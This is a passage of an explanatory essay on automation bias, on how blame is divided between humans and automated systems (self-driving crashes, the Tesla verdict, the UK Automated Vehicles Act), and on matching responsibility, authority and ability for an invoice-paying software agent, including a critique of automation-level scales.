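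The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the instruments showed they were wrong. About 23% of these students followed all six. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others.

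In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave every participant the same kind of aid and varied what they were accountable for. Some had to answer for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for something narrower, such as how quickly they responded, and some for nothing. People accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed had no such benefit. Judging a clerk at the invoice company by how quickly she clears invoices is therefore unlikely to help her catch the system's errors.

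A smaller experiment is consistent with this finding. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

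Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Pilots may already feel accountable for every flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Or careful people may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Writing a clerk's name in a document probably won't make her more careful unless she also accepts the duty as hers.

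### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

Without an agreed statement of who is responsible, people decide after the event, and their judgements follow their own patterns. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to read about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death.

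When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, and whether the driver was human or a machine made almost no difference.

The results changed when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both had now made a mistake, but participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The machine's rating depended on who shared the driving, as the averages for these missed interventions show:

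| Who was driving | First study (786 people) | Second study (382 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 53.4 | 48.5 |

(The "machine" ratings combine those for the car and for the company that made it. In the first study, the machine-only car had two machine drivers, and in the second it had one.)

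People therefore blamed the machine 11 to 27 points less when a human was present, although the machine had made the same sort of mistake. Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries may set safety standards too low if legislators leave the standards to them.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but 4, 11 and 3 points in the next three. The 3-point gap came from the largest sample, of 2,000 people. The published averages for the first two studies also combine blame with causal responsibility, so they can't show whether participants thought the machine contributed less to the death or only that it was less at fault for it.

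Other research is mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites an experiment in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when a human had. The title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* states a result closer to that of Awad and colleagues. The study's participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. In the study of people's urge to punish AI, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Adding a human check may therefore expose the checker to blame, whether or not the check works.

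### How the law divides responsibility

Courts and legislators don't have to follow either causal measures or public opinion. A recent American case and a British statute show two methods, one applied after a crash and the other before any crash.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective design and had failed to warn drivers properly.

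On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, so the result may still change.

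The 33% is a legal finding of fault, not a measurement of how much of the driving Autopilot did or how strongly it influenced the crash. This is clear from the punitive damages, which are more than four times Tesla's share of the compensation. The driver's larger share fits the pattern Awad and colleagues found, but one verdict can't confirm it, especially since the jurors had heard weeks of evidence about a particular driver who had looked away from the road.

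The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. Before a car may legally drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it, and a company must be registered as its *authorised self-driving entity*. That company answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but still has other duties, such as insuring it. This immunity ends a set period after the car signals the user to take over, even if the user hasn't responded. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator takes on further duties.

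Compensation follows a separate rule. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to wait for the manufacturer and driver to resolve a dispute about the software.

The 2024 act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations and a statement of safety principles. In June 2025, the government said that it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027 and would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The user's immunity applies only to an authorised car, so a person who uses an ordinary driver-assistance system today still answers for the driving. (The industry's numbered levels of driving automation don't decide this. The authorisation does.)

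Under the British approach, the company knows before it sells the car that it will answer for the driving, so it has a reason to make the car safer. Any organisation can copy this advantage. The Florida verdict may also influence manufacturers, but it came only after years of litigation, and the next jury could assign different percentages of fault.

### Naming someone for each kind of failure

A statement of responsibility should start with the ways the work can go wrong. For each kind of failure, it should say which person or organisation has the duty to prevent or catch it, what they must be able to show afterwards, and who bears the loss. A statement that says only "The controller is responsible for the agent" leaves the controller answering for failures in other departments, as in the case of the changed bank details.

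The invoice company might write this before it switches the agent on:

| Failure | Who has the duty | What they must be able to show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a small invoice or matches it to the wrong order, and pays it. | Finance controller | The error rate that the controller accepted, and a record of log checks | The company |
| The clerk releases a large payment that the agent wrongly recommended. | Clerk | What she checked before releasing it | The company |
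| A payment goes to a fraudster because the supplier's bank details are wrong. | Head of purchasing | A record of the call to the supplier | The company or its insurer |
| The agent stops overnight and payments are late. | Technician on call | When the alarm sounded and what the technician did | The company |
| A new version of the model makes more errors. | Vendor | Test results from before the release | The vendor, up to a limit in the contract |
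| Someone raises the agent's payment limit without permission. | Head of IT | Who could edit the settings, and every change made | The company |
| Anything else goes wrong with a payment that the agent releases. | Finance controller | What happened and what will change | The company |

One named person answers for each failure. If the clerk and the controller shared the duty for large payments, each might assume the other was checking, which is the diffusion of responsibility that the hiring study describes. Other people can still help, and the company can name a deputy to cover holidays.

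The table moves the duty for bank details from the controller to the head of purchasing, whose staff enter them. The head of purchasing would have to explain a loss from fraud but wouldn't always deserve the blame. If a fraudster intercepted the telephone call and deceived a careful employee, the explanation could show that everyone had acted properly.

Everyone named in the table should agree to their part before the agent starts. A duty is more likely to affect how staff work if they have agreed to it, and asking them first lets them object if they can't do it. The vendor's agreement has to be in a contract, because an internal document can't bind another company. The table also doesn't determine what the company owes a supplier or what a court will conclude, although it may be useful evidence of who was supposed to do what.

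The last row matters because no list of failures is complete. Without it, nobody would be assigned to answer for a new kind of error, and the company would have to choose someone after the money was lost.

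## Checking the four statements against one another

The four statements can all be accurate and consistent with one another, yet describe an arrangement that can't work. The invoice agent releases 900 small payments a month without asking anyone and runs all night unattended, and the finance controller is responsible for what it pays. The controller therefore has to catch errors in 900 payments a month, but nobody has checked whether the controller has time to do this.

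This is an *authority–responsibility mismatch*, in which one actor has the authority to perform a task and another is responsible for its outcome. The company can change one of its four statements without changing the others, but doing so may make another impossible to fulfill.

### The double bind

Ijtsma and colleagues credit David Woods with first identifying such mismatches. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods considered a hypothetical computer consultant that collects data from its user, works out a solution and presents it. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine. Woods doubted that users have this authority in practice, because they can only accept or reject the solution. Some may always reject it, perhaps by finding reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others may never do so because the consequences of a mistaken override would be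 too serious, and so leave the decision to the machine. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind.

The clerk who releases large payments could be blamed in hindsight whether or not she follows the agent's recommendation. If she refuses a payment the agent recommended and the invoice was genuine, she has delayed a supplier for nothing. If she releases it and the invoice was false, she should have checked. If she rightly suspects a problem but can't work out what it is, she has still failed to solve it.

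She could protect herself by processing each invoice from scratch and comparing her answer with the agent's, but then the company would pay for the work twice. She would also need to stay good at a job she no longer does regularly, and Woods worried about this loss of skill. He quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that does nearly the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer then has to rethink the entire design because he doesn't know why the program placed things as it did.

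Written rules can create the same bind without any computer. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers at one American plant told their staff to follow written procedures exactly. Some procedures were incomplete or contradictory, so a worker could be in the wrong for either following a bad procedure or departing from it. The staff coped by covertly doing what they thought their managers wanted instead of following the procedures.

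Woods and Cook (2002), in *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error*, warn organisations against treating "human error" as an explanation after a failure. The clerk's double bind is a good reason for the warning, since her replacement would face the same choices. Researchers on highly automated cars cite Woods and Cook for the link between authority and responsibility, and add ability to it.

### Responsibility within authority, authority within ability

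The car researchers' rule is that an actor's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

They consider it unfair to hold people responsible for what they weren't allowed or able to control, and unwise to let an actor do what it can't do well. The most extreme violation they mention is a machine that does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

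Responsibility and authority have no common unit, so the symbols are less exact than they look. The rule works better as a set of questions about each class of action. The controller has the authority to lower the agent's limit or switch the agent off, but lacks time, which is part of ability. If the clerk had to answer for the agent's payments but could neither stop them nor change the limit, she would lack authority, and more time wouldn't help.

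The rule leaves out autonomy and the level of automation, but both affect whether the responsible person can do what the duty requires. A full check therefore makes at least four comparisons:

| Compare | Question | Answer for the small payments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility with authority | Can the person who answers for the action stop it or change the rules for it? | Yes. The controller sets the agent's limits. |
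| Authority with ability | Can the party that may act do so reliably? | Probably, if suppliers use familiar formats. |
| Responsibility with autonomy | Will the responsible person learn of an error while there is still time to correct it? | Only if the bank can still recall the payment at 08:00. |
| Responsibility with level of automation | Can the responsible person check as much work as the machine does? | No, as the hours below show. |

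The car researchers knowingly break their own rule in one case. Their design lets the car take over when an emergency develops too fast for the driver to react. Under the rule, she would then lose her authority to intervene because she can't handle the situation. The design still leaves her the right to take back control, because the law required that drivers could always override the machine.

This looks like a concession to lawyers, but no assignment of authority would have satisfied the rule. If the driver remains responsible for an emergency that she is too slow to handle, her responsibility already exceeds her ability. Letting her override gives her more authority than ability. Taking the override away would leave her with more responsibility than authority. The arrangement can become consistent only if someone else takes over the responsibility, as Britain's 2024 act arranges for authorised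 self-driving cars. (Whether the override makes her safer is a separate question, which depends on the error rates discussed under final authority.)

Ability can also change while a system is running, so an arrangement that passes the check at first may fail it later. When the sensors in the researchers' prototype cars are about to reach their limits, the car prompts the driver to take over. It gives up control only after a clear sign that she has done so, such as pressure on a pedal or force on the steering wheel. If no sign comes, the car brings itself to a safe stop. If it gave up control without waiting for the sign, the driver might rely on it to steer for a few seconds after it had stopped steering. Similarly, when the controller at the invoice company goes on holiday, the company could leave the duty with the controller until a deputy confirms taking it on.

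### Counting the extra work in a simulation

A mismatch creates work because the responsible party has to find out what the other party is doing. Ijtsma and colleagues built a computer simulation to count this work before anyone adopts a new way of running air traffic. Three aircraft approach Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, one from the west and two from the east, 60 seconds apart. The two streams merge to land on the same runway. The western aircraft can also ask to land first, as a medical flight might, so that the other two must manoeuvre to get behind it. The actors in the simulation are the three flight crews and one air traffic controller.

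The researchers sorted the work into eight groups of tasks and divided them between air and ground in five ways:

| Division | Groups that the flight crews have | Groups that the air traffic controller has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All eight |
| 2 | Following the descent path, steering, and configuring the aircraft | The other five |
| 3 | The same three, and controlling speed | The other four |
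| 4 | The same four, and managing the route | The other three |
| 5 | All eight | None |

They used these divisions both for who performs the tasks and for who is responsible for them, and pairing them in every way gave 25 arrangements. In five of these, the actor that performed a task was always responsible for it. In the other 20, the performer and the responsible actor differed for between one and eight of the groups. Whenever they differed, the software gave the responsible actor a monitoring action. It also recorded each time an actor needed information that another had set.

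As expected, when the crews had more authority, they had more tasks to perform and the controller had fewer. The amount of monitoring depended on how the two divisions combined. The total demand on an actor, counting both tasks and monitoring, depended more on who was responsible than on who performed the work. A planner who considered only who performs each task would therefore miss much of the demand.

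One arrangement shows how unevenly that load can fall. The crews controlled their own speed while the air traffic controller remained responsible for it, and all other tasks matched. The controller still had three bursts of heavy monitoring, starting 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the run, as well as peaks of ordinary work between 350 and 480 seconds. (A caption in the paper gives the reverse arrangement, but the controller would then have had nothing to monitor.)

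Mismatches also increased the need for communication. For ordinary tasks, the actors needed the most information from each other when air and ground shared the work about equally, since an actor that does all the work has no one else to get information from. The information needed for monitoring depended instead on the mismatches.

These results are counts, and they rest on strong simplifications. The simulated crews and controller act instantly and never make mistakes. A monitoring action only marks that somebody would have to check something, and doesn't model how long the check takes or whether it would reveal an error. A real controller might watch several aircraft with one glance at a screen, or might need half a minute to understand what one crew is doing.

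The greater weight of responsibility may also be specific to this scenario. If each monitoring action counts the same as the task it accompanies, an actor who performs a task without answering for it has one thing to do, and so does an actor who answers for it without performing it. By that reasoning alone, the division of tasks and the division of responsibility should matter equally.

The simplifications are useful because better training can't fix an arrangement that would overload even people who never hesitate or make mistakes. A person may be able to do each check on her list but not all of them together. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, similarly require that each team member, human or machine, be able to perform all its functions together, including coordinating with the others.

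A drawing can reveal mismatches with less work than a simulation. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) extends a notation for *task models*, diagrams that break a job into smaller tasks. The human and the software each have a diagram, which shows who performs what. A crown marks a task in which that party has the authority to decide, and a pair of scales marks one for which it is responsible. Arrows link the tasks marked with scales to their expected and actual results.

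Someone checking a handover could search such a diagram for outcomes that one party decides and another answers for. Bouzekri and colleagues demonstrate the notation only on a simple number game, so its value for a large system is not yet shown. They also put a pair of scales on tasks that the software performs, to record that the software influences the result. A company using the notation would still have to write the name of a person or organisation beside each pair.

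### Thirty hours of checking

The invoice company can do the same count by hand. If checking a payment in the log takes two minutes, the 900 small payments need

900 × 2 minutes = 1,800 minutes = 30 hours a month.

The agent makes about 30 payments a night, so checking them all takes an hour every morning. Suppose the controller has only ten hours a month to check payments. That is enough for 300, a third of the month's total, and the controller is responsible for the other 600, which nobody has checked.

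The 30 hours of checking also lower the level of automation. The earlier estimate that the agent replaced 94% of staff time counted the clerk's work on large payments but no checking of small ones. The figure falls to 88% with ten hours of checking and to 76% with the full 30. The manager needs one of these lower figures to plan next year's staff.

The company has several ways to deal with the missing 20 hours:

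| Remedy | Effect on the hours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the agent's limit so that it releases only 300 payments | Checking falls to 10 hours. | The clerk needs 60 more hours to review and release the other 600. |
| Check the 300 riskiest payments | Checking stays at 10 hours. | Nobody looks at the other 600. |
| Add staff | Someone supplies the missing 20 hours. | The company pays for them every month. |
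| Give the controller a better tool | All 900 checks fit into 10 hours if each takes 40 seconds. | Quick checks may miss errors. |
| Make the clerk responsible instead | The 30 hours move to the clerk. | She needs the time, and authority over the agent too. |

Lowering the limit is the worst of these for ordinary payments, because it adds 60 hours to the clerk's work and saves the controller 20. A narrower restriction that stops the agent from paying any supplier whose bank details have recently changed would work much better. If this sent the clerk 20 payments a month, she would spend only two more hours, on the payments most likely to involve fraud.

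The agent's everyday errors do little to justify adding staff to check every payment. At the rate assumed earlier, one wrong payment in a thousand, these errors cost about $8,600 a year. Checking every payment takes 360 hours a year. Even if the checks found every error and the bank returned all the money, they would save only about $24 per hour of work.

A better reason to check is the risk of rare large failures, such as a fraudster sending 200 false invoices at once. The controller should choose most of the 300 payments by risk, looking first at new suppliers, unusual amounts and unfamiliar formats. The controller should still pick some at random, because a list of known risks won't include a new kind of fault. If a fault affected 5% of the remaining payments, a random sample of 50 would include at least one faulty payment about 92% of the time. If it affected only 1%, the chance would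 be about 39%.

A better tool helps most if it shows the controller the evidence. Woods argued that a computer's output is more useful as information for a person's own decision than as a solution to accept or reject. A screen showing the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details side by side would probably speed up checking without reducing it to clicking "approve". The company could plant a few false payments to test whether the faster checks still catch them.

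Moving responsibility helps only if the new holder has more time, information or power than the old one. The vendor can test and repair the model, so it is well placed to answer for a faulty update, but it can't know whether the goods on an invoice arrived. The company can also limit the controller's duty to doing the 300 checks and keeping the error rate below an agreed level, and accept the losses that get through. The directors should agree to this in writing, because after a bad loss they may remember only that the controller was responsible for the agent.

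The best choice is probably to combine a hold on changed bank details, checks chosen mostly by risk, and the smaller duty. Almost all of this work fits into the hours the company already has, and the arrangement makes clear that nobody will see some of the payments.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

If an organisation leaves a mismatch uncorrected, the person closest to the machine may be blamed for the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies accidents in which people blamed an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but in these accidents the operator takes the blame and the technology continues to look faultless.

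Three Mile Island fits this description well. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. A front-page headline two weeks later blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make it worse, but they had the authority to stop the pumps without the information they needed to decide whether they should.

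Elish's most recent case is a harder test, because the operator could have been watching the road. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off whenever that software was driving. Blame concentrated early on the safety driver, as Elish describes. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

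She was writing before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, and she began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's self-driving division contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against the complacency that automation encourages.

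The NTSB's findings support only part of Elish's interpretation. The operator had the authority to brake, and she reduced her ability to use it by looking at her phone, so some of the blame was hers. Blaming her alone would still have been a mistake, because Uber relied on one person's attention to catch its software's failures, switched off a second safeguard, and did too little to make sure she was paying attention. Elish's concept therefore doesn't establish that the operator is innocent, and is most useful as a reminder to list everyone who had some control.

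Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mostly after well-publicised accidents, when people look for an explanation before investigators have one. A statement of responsibility that everyone agreed to beforehand gives people a better basis for assigning blame than who was nearest.

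### Why many mismatches are harmless

A sceptic could object that mismatches are normal in any organisation, and that management would be impossible if every mismatch were a defect. A hospital's director answers for operations that surgeons perform, and a newspaper's editor answers for articles that reporters write.

The objection is correct, and it applies even more strongly to machines. Woods observes that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over authority and responsibility together. A machine can't take responsibility, so whenever it acts on its own authority, some person or organisation must answer for what it did. A company that allowed no mismatch between authority and responsibility could never let its agent pay anything.

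A mismatch is workable when the responsible party can monitor the work and intervene. The director can review the surgeons' results and suspend a surgeon, and the editor can read an article before it appears. Reporters and surgeons also answer for their own work, so they have reasons to be careful and to speak up when they are unsure. An invoice agent has no such stake, and it will stop at a doubtful invoice only if someone designed it to.

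The same arrangement can work for one payment and not for another. If the agent misreads an $800 invoice at 22:00, the controller can find the error in the log at 08:00 and ask the bank to recall the money. If the bank can't recall it, the controller can only use the log to see what the company has lost. The company needs to check payments of that kind before the money leaves, or decide in advance to bear the loss.

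## Choosing between one level and four separate statements

A company with 200 software agents may not want to write four statements and a set of checks for each of them. A single level fits in one column of a spreadsheet, and a manager can sort by it. Researchers disagree about whether this convenience is worth the loss of detail, and some would stop using levels altogether.

### The case for one ladder

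A single level is quick to state, and an engineer, a manager and a regulator can all discuss "level 3" without first agreeing on what authority means. Zheng and colleagues give their levels nicknames such as "eyes on" and "mind off", and report that these have worked well for communication inside ExxonMobil.

A ladder also loses little information if the four quantities usually rise together. Suppose each can be low, medium or high, giving 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A ladder with three rungs accurately describes only three of these: all low, all medium and all high. If 190 of the company's 200 agents fit one of the three, the ladder describes 95% of them accurately. There is some reason to expect this pattern, since companies often let an agent act without asking so that they can stop watching it. However, the ladder doesn't show which ten agents are the exceptions, and an auditor would probably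 want to know about those first.

The human-factors researcher David Kaber defended levels of automation in *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling*, the lead article in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, and proposed describing each level in more detail, including its likely effects on people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017) disagreed with him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, but summarised his two reasons for keeping levels: they are handy, and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Wickens (2017) also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argued that changes to his own model of the "degree of automation" could meet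 some of Kaber's concerns.

In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) gave the original kind of ladder a narrower use. Designers would use it at the concept stage to list feasible ways of dividing the work and estimate their results, then turn to other methods as the design became more detailed. This is probably the best use for a ladder. A company that has only begun to consider having an agent pay its invoices hasn't yet chosen a payment limit or decided who will read the log, so a rough level leaves out very little.

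### What the levels of driving automation contain

The best-known scale of automation levels today is probably J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International. It defines six levels by who performs each part of the driving while the system is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
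| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

(A level 4 system works only on certain roads or in certain conditions, while a level 5 system works wherever a person could reasonably drive.)

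At levels 2 and 3, the car can steer and brake in exactly the same way. But at level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, while at level 3 she may look away as long as she is ready to take over when the car alerts her. Watching the road is part of driving, so the level of automation rises when the car does it instead. The car's autonomy rises too, because it can drive for a while without human attention.

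J3016 is more informative than the ten-level ladder because each number stands for a fixed set of answers. Each level effectively combines a few separate statements, and SAE included the six combinations it considered useful. But researchers disagree about what belongs in each set. According to EE World Online, Kaber thinks that people should do more at level 3 than SAE requires, particularly in navigating and in monitoring both the surroundings and the system. To follow that argument, readers need to know the separate answers behind the number.

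The standard also leaves out much of what the other statements would record. A level specifies what the driver *must* do, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 while its driver reaches for a dropped phone. SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so the number alone doesn't determine who is responsible for a crash. As Jamieson and Skraaning point out, the standard excludes systems such as automatic emergency braking. A car with no other automation can therefore be at level 0 even though it has the authority to brake hard without its driver's approval.

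SAE avoids the word "autonomous" in the standard. It explains that robotics and AI researchers had long used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, but that its use later broadened until it meant the same as "automated". SAE objects that this broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with anything outside it, and that even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, since they follow their users' commands. Returning to the original sense wouldn't have made the word precise, because that sense already combined ability with authority.

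Readers can also take numbered levels as an order of progress. In *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, on the blog 4brad, Brad Templeton recalls that many people in car companies liked the idea of a progression because it meant their experience with driver-assistance systems had put them on the right course. Most companies from outside the industry ignored the progression and started directly on cars that drive themselves. Templeton says that SAE's second version added a warning not to treat the numbering as an ordering, partly at his urging. An essay published by Technology and Society similarly objects that a scheme makes a poor roadmap if it points in one direction and leaves out whether the destination is desirable.

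Raising automation one level at a time may be dangerous. Kaber describes a paradox in which early automation handles minor hazards and leaves the driver to handle more serious ones with little warning. Drivers then get less practice, and their skills may fade faster than engineers can build systems to replace those skills. A car one level higher could then be less safe than the car it replaced.

### Two scales with several answers on each rung

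Zheng and colleagues fix one of these problems by rating capability and permission on separate scales. Their capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that can run entire operations by itself. Their scale of allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. A system's capability limits what it may be allowed to do, and reviewers then choose a permitted level by considering risk, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who would be accountable.

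They describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below that ceiling. The first finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts jobs to fill them. They rate it C4 because it can plan several steps towards a goal. It runs at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen job could corrupt data that depends on the result. The second system helps engineers deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

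The first example shows the benefit of the separation most clearly. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also run the data system at A2, with people making every repair, and move it between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. On a single scale, moving it from A3 to A2 would make the system look less capable.

The permission scale itself still combines several things:

| Allowed level | What people do | Scope of the agent's work | What a failure usually means |
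|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Call the agent for each task | One local task | An error that the same person corrects |
| A2 | Give instructions and make the decisions | Decision support | Bad advice |
| A3 | Supervise | A workflow | An unwanted action, which people can often reverse |
| A4 | Set goals and limits | A whole system | A mistake in the design |
| A5 | Set policies | The organisation | A gap in governance or accountability |

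An agent can be at different levels in these columns. One that prepares every payment for a whole organisation but needs a director's approval for each would be at A5 for scope and A3 for supervision. The invoice agent's scope suggests A3, because paying invoices is a workflow, but its supervision suggests A4, because nobody supervises the individual steps at night.

A3 also covers two very different permissions. An agent may act with human approval, or without it if people can reverse the action or limit the harm. An invoice agent that needs the clerk's consent for every payment is at A3. If the company dropped that requirement and relied on the bank to recall wrong payments, the agent could stay at A3, even though it would now make 900 payments a month without anyone's approval.

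The order of the levels is also questionable, because an agent that moves up from A1 to A2 loses permission to act. At A1 it carries out small tasks when someone calls it, while at A2 it only makes recommendations and people do everything else.

Unlike most ladders, this one includes accountability, but a level can't specify who is accountable, such as the finance controller or the head of purchasing. Kaber's 2018 article lists among the criticisms of levels in general that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". A separate statement of responsibility addresses this criticism directly.

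Supporters of separate statements can therefore point to systems at the same level that carry different risks. Zheng and colleagues would probably reply that reviewers see the details in the risk assessment before they choose a level. This is a fair reply for the reviewers, but a manager who later sees only "A3" in a spreadsheet doesn't have those details.

### The case for dropping levels

The US Defense Science Board went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics recommended that the Department of Defense, which the board advises, stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the members unanimously found such definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

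The board objected mainly to using levels as a plan for development. It complained that people often misread Sheridan's levels as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle operates at one level. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each one differently from one moment to the next. The board also thought that attempts to define autonomy had wasted time and money. But it accepted that levels had been a tool for describing what was happening in a system, so its criticism applies less to levels used as a rough description.

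Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent and encourage designers to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. Their most important objection is that levels divide duties between human and machine, while many of the hardest design problems concern teamwork. For example, when the invoice agent sets aside a doubtful invoice, the clerk needs to see what it found and why it stopped. A badly designed agent could have the same level of automation but give her only a red flag, and she might then have to start from the beginning.

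*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* draws on work by John Lee to contrast two perspectives, "who does what" and "how to work together". Jamieson and Skraaning faced questions of the second kind while planning highly automated nuclear plants. They asked whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to that agent or everyone should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

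They also report that some industries had tried levels and given up on them. According to a 2013 report for the FAA, several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their cockpits but dropped them after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations can't be ranked in a single order. This is good evidence against using a single scale of levels, even just to describe automation. Weaker evidence comes from a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful and nobody said yes.

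Researchers have also tested whether levels predict how well people perform. A review by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects, but only four included people who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. For each experiment, they give the correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task in normal conditions, where +1 means performance rose with automation and −1 means it fell. The five values are −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and +1.

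These values show no consistent pattern. A zero is weak evidence that automation had no effect, because the method counts two conditions as tied unless the difference between them is statistically significant, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work, but they doubt that more detailed levels would help with complex work because they suspect the concept itself is faulty.

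### Whether four statements avoid the same objections

The four statements also describe who does what, so some of these criticisms apply to them too. The commentaries on Kaber's article are a useful test of this. Miller (2017) uses an e-mail filter to show how one level can misrepresent a system. The filter might delete known viruses without telling the user, move likely spam to a folder that the user can check, and deliver everything else. The table adds Kaber's summaries of complaints from four other commentators.

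| Commentator | Complaint about levels | Would four statements help? |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | One level for a whole system hides what its parts do. | Yes, if someone writes them separately for each class of action. |
| Naikar | A level gives who does the work but not who could do it. | Mostly, if they also record ability. |
| Lee | Automation isn't a single independent element, because other actors in its surroundings also matter. | Partly. The conditions for running alone can list some of them. |
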